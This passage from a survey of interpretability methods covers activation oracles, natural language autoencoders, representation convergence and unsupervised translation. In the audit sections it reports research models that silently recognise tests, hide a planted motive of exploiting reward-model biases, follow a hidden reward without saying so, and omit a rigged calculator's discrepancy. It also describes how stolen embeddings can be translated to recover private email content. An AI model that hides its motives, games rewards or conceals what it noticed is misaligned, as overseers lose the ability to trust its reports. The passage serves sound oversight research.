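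Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested automated labelling on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models, and had Llama-3.1-70B label 100 features from each. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels for the randomised models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave a model a new random vector each time a word appeared.

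The labels for the random networks may still have been accurate. Even a random network computes different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one particular word, and a label naming that word will predict well when the feature is active. In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they mostly still responded to one or a few. A good score is therefore evidence that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that the model had to learn anything to compute the feature.

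Labels based on passages can also miss what a feature does to the output, as with the neuron that adds "John". In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) produced labels without using passages. They added a feature's direction to a language model's activations and trained the model's later layers to write the label. With 24,000 training examples, the new labels agreed with existing ones for about 51 to 79 per cent of unseen features from a quarter of the way through the model, and about 25 to 52 per cent of those from near the end, depending on the test set. The existing labels, which also served as training data, were themselves based on passages. The experiment therefore shows that a model can often reproduce such a label from the direction alone, but not that the new label is more accurate.

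### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The copy's prompt contains a placeholder and a question, and the researchers add the activation at the placeholder after the copy's second layer. If r is the copy's own activation there and h is the one they want to read, the new value, as Denamganaï (2026) gives it in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, is

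r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖,

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. For example, if r = (3, 4) and h = (0, 20), then r has length 5, so h shrinks to (0, 5) and the new value is (3, 9). The rescaling gives the inserted activation the same length as the one already there. The copy then answers the question in the ordinary way.

Training uses questions with known answers. Some are about hidden instructions the model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others are about the words just before or after the activation. The last kind makes up about 600,000 of roughly a million examples, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about attempts to use the published oracles.

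Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word from the model's activations. According to a summary by the research programme MATS, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals on all four main tasks, and were the best method of any kind on three. The oracles' training had not included models with secrets, so what they learned carried over to a new kind of question.

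The results were worse on other tasks related to safety. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that answers were often too vague to be proved wrong and became confidently false when the researchers pressed for details. Many apparent successes could also be explained more simply by what the paper calls text inversion, in which an oracle trained mostly to predict nearby words works out roughly what the model was reading and answers from that. Such an answer may be correct, but anyone with the text could have given it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training questions designed to prevent text inversion made the answers modestly less vague and less likely to include invented details.

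The question also causes a problem by suggesting what to look for. If an investigator asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer while using little information from the activation. Investigators also can't ask about concepts they don't have.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no questions and no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. If R(z) is its attempt, the loss is

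L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error of someone who ignores the text and always guesses the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the text was no help.

For example, suppose the three throws in the rock, paper and scissors triangle are equally common, with activations (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Their average is (0, 0), and each is at distance 1 from it, so the denominator is 1. Suppose also that the verbalizer writes "rock" for rock and "not rock" for the other two. The reconstructor can get rock exactly right. For "not rock", its best output is halfway between paper and scissors, at (−½, 0), which gives a squared error of 3/4 for each. The loss is (0 + 3/4 + 3/4)/3 = ½, so the fraction of variance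 explained is 1 − ½ = ½. If the verbalizer learned to write "paper" and "scissors", that fraction would rise to 1.

The two copies learn differently. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce the error. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is a choice of words. Instead, the verbalizer generates several descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

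This loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. The researchers therefore start with supervised training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. They also penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The supervised training alone brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

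Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reading activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The final reconstruction scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanations also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, although some gains were small. On a classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores of the three models but the best results on four of the five tests. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show much, but it is a first sign that better reconstruction does not always mean more useful text.

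The two copies could also have developed a private code that looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled the order of their points. Each change reduced the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model replied, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. This case is the most convincing because the explanations led to a discovery that people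 could confirm independently.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this.

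Researchers can also use the reconstructor to intervene on the model. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

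Adding a direction for "mouse" might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference, odd answers became much more common. Adding a random direction had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

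Anthropic mainly used the explanations to find out whether the model recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers took explanations at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of responses were flagged in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. It also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested.

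The measure missed some obvious cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model stated its suspicions more often than the explanations revealed them. Even explanations taken right next to such a statement omitted the suspicion. An explanation that omits a thought is therefore poor evidence that the thought is absent.

### A benchmark with a planted motive

In a more demanding test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because the study claimed that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The auditor succeeded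 if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in its own scoring.

The auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent without the autoencoder, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected the model's habits. The choice of layer also mattered, because autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases without mentioning reward models.

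This is a real improvement over the earlier tools, though the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The result is also weaker evidence about unfamiliar content than it may seem, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer from a copy of the model they were auditing. Although the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned the invented study, the verbalizer's weights already contained information about it, so the verbalizer didn't have to learn about the study from the activations alone.

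### Confabulation

The explanations also contain many invented details. For the couplet about the carrot, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean history, another named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims about the text "substantial", and it stayed roughly flat throughout training even as reconstruction improved.

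The explanations are more often right about the general theme than about names or quotations, and claims that recur at several nearby positions are more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for themes and tries to confirm important findings by other methods.

More training did not remove the false claims from explanations, even though deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. This is probably because a false detail can still be useful. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder off with implausible claims. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as the standard version, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

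Bazzani and Mossing (2026), one of whom was among Anthropic's original researchers, tried to reduce the problem in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* by adding a reward for claims that another model judged to be true. Applying the reward throughout training made the explanations vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Applying it only for a short period at the end improved accuracy substantially and kept the text nearly as specific as before. The judge could check claims about the text and how it might continue, but claims about the model's inner state earned no reward or penalty. Investigators most need to trust claims about the inner state, and this method doesn't make them more reliable, except perhaps by accident.

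### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A verbalizer is a capable language model with knowledge of its own, so even a true explanation may not come from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied this problem in two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Researchers had often tested such methods on simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a language model that saw only the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, that model and LIT each got 64 per cent right, and Patchscopes got 38 per cent, so tests like these can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

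Li and colleagues then trained a model on biographies of invented people, including their tastes and countries. Neither method recovered any of these facts from the model's activations. Next, they tested a verbalizer that had been trained on the biographies with a model that had not. The verbalizer's answers matched the biographies 12 to 50 per cent of the time, although the activations could not have contained those facts. Some matches may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer was clearly also using what it had learned in its own training.

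Natural language autoencoders do better on a test with a stronger control. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to play Taboo with the secret word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They explained the copies' activations using verbalizers trained only on the original models, which had no secret. The explanations stated the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

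Text inversion can't explain this. When the three copies were given identical prompts containing none of the secret words, the explanations of each copy's activations contained that copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. A verbalizer that only guessed the nearby text would have given the same answers for all three copies, so the information must have come from the activations.

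Verbalizers can also describe activations that no text has produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman. At the most informative position, the explanations included the expected word, such as "queen", 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. The researchers also subtracted an original model's activations from those of a Taboo player, and descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models. An existing verbalizer generally worked well on lightly fine-tuned copies, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

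Secrets that nobody planted are harder to test, but Bazzani and Mossing found some examples. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so it seems to pick up on things it can't readily report. However, the verbalizer was first trained to imitate descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, and may have learned some of these inferences from it.

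### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Two papers from October 2026 argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of a two-part description of an activation. The first part lists the apologetic words that activate it, such as "sorry", and the second interprets it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose, would hardly change the reconstruction score.

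They make the same point about Anthropic's evidence that models recognise tests. The experiments show that some state in the model differs between tests and ordinary use. But that state might represent the model's belief that it is being tested, or only how artificial the prompt looks. Making the prompts more realistic would affect both in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They describe the verbalizer as a black box that could infer more than the activation contains, and they recommend treating its explanations as hypotheses to be checked by other means. Šekrst and Geld accept this advice but reply that it is least useful when people most need it. Investigators can check an explanation of why a model answered in Russian, but they may have nothing to check an explanation of a real model's hidden goal against. Interventions partly address this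 problem. When changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text changes the model's choice, the edited text has at least correctly predicted an effect, but this doesn't settle whether the state is a belief about rewards or simply a representation of the instructions.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a correct reading. In the triangle example, suppose the verbalizer writes "paper" for rock, "scissors" for paper and "rock" for scissors. If the reconstructor learns the same convention, it recovers every activation perfectly, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 although every description is false. The proof covers any consistent relabelling. Such a swap is unlikely in practice, because the verbalizer and reconstructor both start from ordinary English and the training penalises large departures from it. Denamganaï tested two autoencoders for such private conventions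 and found signs of them in one, but they didn't account for the failures described next.

In the main experiment, a language model acting as judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among fluent alternatives, each with one or two claims changed. Denamganaï measured how much of the gap between the judge's score with shuffled evidence and a perfect score was closed by the real evidence. If the judge scored 50 per cent with shuffled evidence, for example, a score of 56 per cent would be a gain of 12 per cent. Reading the explanations gave judges a gain of 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for reading the conversation itself. Yet the Qwen explanations were quite good at identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent. An activation oracle's answers gave the judge a gain of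 only 19 per cent, so the weakness isn't limited to autoencoders.

Anyone who has the conversation can see what was in it without an explanation. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether the explanations reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation can't show. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about whether it had caused the answer.

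Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit on a different test with hints, where performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training. They don't reply to the October critics in their November paper, but they consider several reasons why an explanation might leave something out. One is that the activation doesn't contain the information, which Denamganaï's probe makes less likely, at least for the models tested there. Another is that the information is present but does little to improve reconstruction. Their results for mathematics problems support the second reason, because the explanations got worse at describing how the model might have solved a problem even as reconstruction kept improving. They call for training objectives closer to what investigators need.

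### Concepts that have no word

All the successes so far involve content that the verbalizer could already put into words. "Moon" is an ordinary word, and the verbalizer in the auditing benchmark had inherited knowledge of the Oxford study. The closest test of unfamiliar content used invented biographies, and two older methods recovered nothing from them. That test is imperfect because an invented country is more an unknown fact than an unknown concept. These studies don't report the same test for natural language autoencoders.

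A verbalizer can describe a concept it has no single word for by combining existing words in new ways. Suppose it has words for rock and paper but none for scissors. It could write "neither rock nor paper", and the reconstructor could recover the activation exactly. A reader who had never heard of scissors would know which activation was meant but couldn't play the game. "The throw that beats paper and loses to rock" would be more useful, because the reader could then use scissors correctly without having a name for it. Both descriptions would earn a perfect score, so training wouldn't favor the one that conveys the concept.

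Other parts of the training favour familiar content. The verbalizer starts by imitating what Claude would mention, and the penalty keeps it close to that style. Reconstruction misses 20 to 40 per cent of the variation, which could include content that is hard to put into words or could be unimportant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be "unverbalizable", such as the trigger for a planted backdoor. Other methods can sometimes detect such a trigger even when the model can't describe it.

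An experiment could test this by giving a model a new concept that researchers can define exactly. For example, they could invent a game in which a tile is valuable if it has more dots than sides, except when it lies next to a red tile. They would fine-tune a model on examples of play without stating the rule, then use probes and interventions to confirm that the model tracks which tiles are valuable. The verbalizer should come from a copy of the model made before the fine-tuning, so that it can't rely on knowledge of the game. People who have never seen the game would then read the verbalizer's explanations and judge whether new tiles are valuable.

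Most of those tiles would be a poor test. If "more dots than sides" gives the right answer for 90 tiles out of 100, a reader who gets 90 right may have learned only the nearest familiar concept. The result should therefore depend on the other ten, where that description gives the wrong answer. A second group should read explanations taken from the model before it learned the game, and a third should see only the text the model saw. If the first group did no better than the other two, the explanations would not have conveyed the rule.

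Researchers could then repeat the test with rules that take more and more words to define, ending with rules generated by a small random network, which may have no short definition. If readers learned the short rules but not the long ones, the obstacle would be the length of the description, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest with their houseboat example. Neologism learning might then help by giving the verbalizer a new word. If readers failed even on one-sentence rules that the probe showed the model had learned, the verbalizer would be naming familiar things near the concept and leaving out the concept itself.

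## Matching one system's representations to another's without a dictionary

A verbalizer can describe a concept only in words it already has. Researchers can also compare, without using words, how two systems arrange the things they represent. If a familiar system and an unfamiliar one arrange the same things in the same pattern, that pattern alone may be enough to match the items in one to those in the other, without a dictionary of pairs already known to correspond.

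### Three items and their distances

Suppose that in a system people understand, the distance is 2 between dog and wolf, 7 between dog and banana, and 8 between wolf and banana. An unfamiliar system has three unlabelled items, x, y and z. The distance is 2 between x and z, 7 between y and z, and 8 between x and y. There are six ways to pair up the items, but only one preserves every distance. The two closest items are x and z, so they must be the dog and the wolf in some order, which makes y the banana. Since z is closer to y than x is, z is the dog and x is the wolf.

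If the dog and the wolf were both at distance 7.5 from the banana, swapping them would leave every distance the same, so two matches would fit equally well. In the rock, paper and scissors triangle, all three distances are equal, so all six matches fit. Knowing which throw beats which rules out three of them. The other three still fit because moving every throw one place round the cycle doesn't change which throw beats which.

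Matches between larger sets are usually less ambiguous. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten items, but a wrong match would have to reproduce all 45 distances between them to fit equally well. In practice two systems agree only roughly, and the method is most likely to confuse similar items. A small error in the distances could swap the dog and the wolf but not the dog and the banana. Newman's objection doesn't apply here, because the match must preserve particular distances and not just any relation. But the method only works if the two systems arrange items similarly.

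### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are likewise partial records of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should end up with similar representations.

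To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items and record how similar each network's activations are for every pair of items. Comparing the activations directly would make little sense when the networks have different coordinates. Huh and colleagues mainly used a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they list the k closest items in each network, count the items that appear in both lists, and divide by k. For example, if k is 2 and the closest items to dog are wolf and cat in one network and wolf and leash in the other, the score for dog is ½. The score for the two networks is the average over all items.

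Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the full table of similarities between items in one network with the same table in another. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned layer, and tests whether the combined network still works. Both methods test whether two patterns agree, but researchers must already know which items correspond, because the methods don't find the match.

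Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. They also compared language models with image models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it agreed with the image models. But agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. The score is the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. With about 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so 0.16 can be far above chance even though most of the neighbours differ.

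They expect convergence partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. For an idealised world, they have a mathematical argument too. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things picked at random. With enough training, the dot product of the activations for a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

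log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If forks and plates each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, and both appear together in 5 per cent, they appear together 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5 times as often as they would by chance. If each object has exactly one word and one image, this ratio is the same for words and pictures, and networks trained on either should learn the same pattern. The argument fails when one medium carries information that the other lacks, such as a belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to photograph.

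### Later evidence for and against convergence

A high similarity score doesn't always reflect something the networks have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Random networks have no model of reality to share, so part of the similarity must come from their architecture and inputs. The same paper proposes that trained models represent their inputs similarly but reason about them differently. It compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike across species while the areas that plan and control movement differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that the score depends partly on the data used for the comparison, and notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are supposed to be converging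 to.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, that similarity measures can't determine what a representation is about. Even if two networks agreed perfectly on a category, it could still mean either "rabbit" or "rabbit or hare". The paper suggests that a technical challenge to the hypothesis, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by Gröger and colleagues, may show the practical consequences of this problem. Most of the evidence concerns images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested models that predict the effects of actions. Plans for non-agentic AI would often need such models.

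The best evidence for convergence comes from an experiment in which one language model had to use another's activations. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, gave a model the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". They took a second model's activations at the word "France", converted them, and put them in place of the first model's activations at "Germany". If the answer changed to "Paris", the transfer had worked. The conversion was

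new activations = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A),

where z is the activations from the second model, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average activations, R is a rotation (reflections count too) and s is a single number that adjusts the scale.

Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the median success rate was 41 per cent. It was 55 per cent when the researchers used the first model's own activations for "France", and at most 2.2 per cent with random or shuffled rotations. More flexible conversions, including a small neural network, rarely did better. The subjects in the test facts were absent from the facts used to find the rotation, so the result goes beyond memorised pairs. But Cheng and colleagues still needed a dictionary, because they fitted each rotation on up to 5,000 facts that both models had learned.

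Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, concludes from this experiment that different networks contain nearly all the same neurons, and that interpretability is probably solvable because concepts have a stable enough layout to move between networks. The experiment is good evidence that models represent countries and authors in compatible ways. But it moved only one set of activations at a time and measured success only on facts both models could already recall, so it can't show what share of two networks is the same. A rotation can also move a representation nobody understands between networks without making it easier to understand.

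### Translating embeddings without pairs

Matching without a dictionary has worked for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. Search engines use them to find texts with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one model's embeddings into another's. For each pair of models, they trained it on a million embeddings from each model. The two sets came from different texts, so no embedding had a known match in the other set.

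The system converts both kinds of embedding into a shared space and then into either model's format. Let F₁ translate from the first model to the second, let F₂ translate back, and let R₁ take an embedding x of the first model into the shared space and return it to its original format. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss is high when another network can tell translated embeddings from real ones. It also applies within the shared space.
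- The reconstruction loss is ‖R₁(x) − x‖², with the same requirement for the second model.
- The cycle loss is ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², again with a counterpart for the other direction.
- The vector space preservation loss is high when the dot products between translated embeddings don't fit the target space.

The dog, wolf and banana example shows why the last of these losses matters. A translator might swap the dog and the banana, then swap them back on the return trip. The cycle loss would be zero, and every translation would look like a real embedding. The mistake would show only in the relations between items. When Jha and colleagues removed either this loss or the cycle loss for one pair of models, the share of texts the translator matched correctly fell from 91 per cent to roughly zero. In a perfectly symmetric case, some wrong matches would satisfy all four losses.

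To measure accuracy, the researchers translated an embedding and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings from the target model came from the same text. Between models with different architectures, the closest embedding was the correct one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. The translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.87 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Three of the five main models were based on BERT, and matching between those was easy because even untranslated embeddings were closest to the correct ones at least 99 per cent of the time.

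Translated embeddings also revealed what private texts were about. Jha and colleagues imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings and knows nothing about the model that made them. After translation, a program that turns embeddings back into text recovered some information from as many as 80 per cent of 50 company emails, depending on the pair of models. The reconstructed text was rough, but it included details such as names, dates and lunch orders.

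Accuracy fell on material unlike the training texts, which came from Wikipedia and search queries. For medical records, translations between different architectures found the right record 1 to 60 per cent of the time. Translations into CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, succeeded 0 to 35 per cent of the time. Training is unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. In one test, reducing one model's share of the data from a million embeddings to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, and reducing it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1 per cent. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same kind of task.

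Vec2vec's translations preserved medical concepts such as "alveolar periostitis", a term absent from its training data, and Jha and colleagues take this as evidence of a universal representation. The result shows that the translator learned more than a list of topics. But vec2vec could translate the term only because both embedding models, which had much broader training, could already represent it. Developers also train embedding models specifically to place similar texts close together, so vec2vec's success is weaker evidence about the activations inside a language model, which no one trains to have that property.

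### A theory prompted by whales

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when translation should be possible without paired examples. They had sperm whales in mind, so they couldn't assume that the two languages covered the same subjects or had similar grammar. Instead, they assumed access to a prior ρ, which estimates how plausible an English text is as a translation. A language model told about whales might provide this prior.

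Given recorded texts x₁, …, x_m and a family of possible translators, the method picks the translator f with the highest value of

ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(x_m)).

The family of translators must include a correct one that gives different texts different translations, and the prior must assign every correct translation a nonzero probability.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with Welsh sentences about which animals eat which. An English speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysidacea, which are small crustaceans. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The first word appears in all of them, so it probably means "eat". There are 24 ways to match the other three Welsh words to the four English animals, but only one fits what the English speaker knows. Only sharks eat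 their own kind, so "siarc" means shark. Sharks' only other prey is salmon, so "eog" means salmon. Salmon eat herring, so "bennog" means herring.

They then analysed large random networks of facts like these. Let n be the number of concepts in English, r the number in the other language, d the average number of facts per concept, and α the degree to which the two sets of facts agree, from 0 to 1. With 99 per cent probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant multiple of

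log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

More recordings reduce the second term but not the first, which represents ambiguities that no amount of data resolves. Doubling d halves the first term, so a language with more facts per concept can be easier to translate. Halving the agreement α quadruples the first term.

Complexity helps because each additional fact is another point where a wrong translation can produce something implausible. Suppose a translator consistently turns "reef" into "ocean basin". "I just returned from the ocean basin" is plausible, but a later sentence places many sea turtles in the deep ocean, where they don't live. GPT-3 gave the passage with this mistake a probability about a thousand times lower than the correct passage.

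Another of their models assumes only that the same random share α of texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", is nonsense in both languages. It assumes nothing about grammar. The error is then at most a constant multiple of log|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)), where |Θ| is the number of possible translators and |T| is the number of texts in the source language. A richer language therefore allows a more complicated translator for the same error bound, provided there are enough recordings.

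The theorems concern artificial languages and give no upper bound on the time needed to find the best translator. The experiments also used synthetic data, in one case with only ten concepts. For interpretability, the assumption about the prior is the most troublesome, because if a network has discovered something true that people would find absurd, a prior based on human writing will favour a familiar mistranslation. Goldwasser and colleagues recognise a related danger, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

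### Items that have no match

Even a perfect translator may be unable to convey an unfamiliar concept. Whales use sonar, and Goldwasser and colleagues allow that the ideal translation of some whale calls might be "something about echolocation". This translation would be correct under their theory, although it leaves out what the whale said about echolocation.

The same thing can happen with distances. Suppose the unfamiliar system has a fourth item, q, close to the wolf and far from the banana. Once the other three are matched, we know where q lies in relation to them, which could be a useful clue. Mendeleev predicted several properties of gallium from the gap below aluminium in his periodic table. But he knew the rules connecting an element's place to its properties, and people may not know the corresponding rules for a network. A program that always returns the nearest match would label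 q "wolf" and hide the fact that it has no counterpart. Researchers could look for items that fit every known concept badly, though a faulty translator would produce these too.

Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence about the world than it seems. Two language models may both place unicorns near horses because people write about them in similar ways, even though unicorns don't exist. Huh and colleagues partly address this by comparing images with text. In one case, they found that colours formed similar patterns in photographs, in text and in human perception. But people choose what to photograph, write the captions and build cameras to suit human eyes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may also steer AI towards human-like representations, and that systems with one narrow purpose might not converge. One of their examples is a protein model, the sort of system people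 might hope to learn something new from.

Like the theorem about natural latents, matching is most reliable where the two systems already agree.

### Can weaker models read stronger ones?

In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), tsogt argued that the platonic representation hypothesis is right and that weaker models can interpret larger ones. This would be valuable because people may have more reason to trust a weak model than a copy of the powerful model they are investigating. The post introduces the argument with a party game in which players describe a secret, such as chocolate, using a vocabulary of only 33 words. Such a small vocabulary can convey so much because the other player already knows what chocolate is.

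Some of Cheng and colleagues' results support the argument. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights received activations from one with 14 billion, 38 per cent of the transfers worked, compared with 63 per cent for the small model's own activations. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights received activations from one with 8 billion, the figures were 43 and 46 per cent. A smaller model can therefore use a larger one's representations of facts they share.

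Earlier work on labelling neurons was less encouraging. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes experiments by Bills and colleagues in which the explanations' scores dropped sharply as the model under study grew, and improved only slowly when a larger model wrote them. That was an early method, and Tigges and colleagues have since obtained much better descriptions of neurons in a large model, so size alone may not explain the drop. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found signs of "privileged access" on three kinds of task, meaning that models have an advantage in explaining their own computations that an outside reader would lack.

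Cheng and colleagues found that activations from another model can even help a model use knowledge it couldn't reach, recovering 18 per cent of the facts it had stored but failed to recall. The answer still came from the receiving model's own weights, so this is unlikely to work for a fact it never learned. That case matters most, and researchers could test it by keeping all mention of chess out of a weaker model's training data and asking it to interpret a stronger model's activations during a game.

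## Cases where people learned something new from a model

Human players have tried to learn chess concepts from a stronger machine. Such cases give the most direct evidence on whether people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a network, because researchers can test the learners before and after. The first test shows whether they lack the concept, and the second, which uses new examples without the model's help, shows whether they have gained it. Researchers therefore don't have to judge whether a label for the concept sounds right. Microscope AI would need people to learn this way routinely.

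A higher second score doesn't show why people improved. They may have improved through practice alone, or by learning from the model's moves, which anyone can watch without looking inside the network. It also matters whether they learned a new concept or only a new fact that familiar concepts can express.

### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

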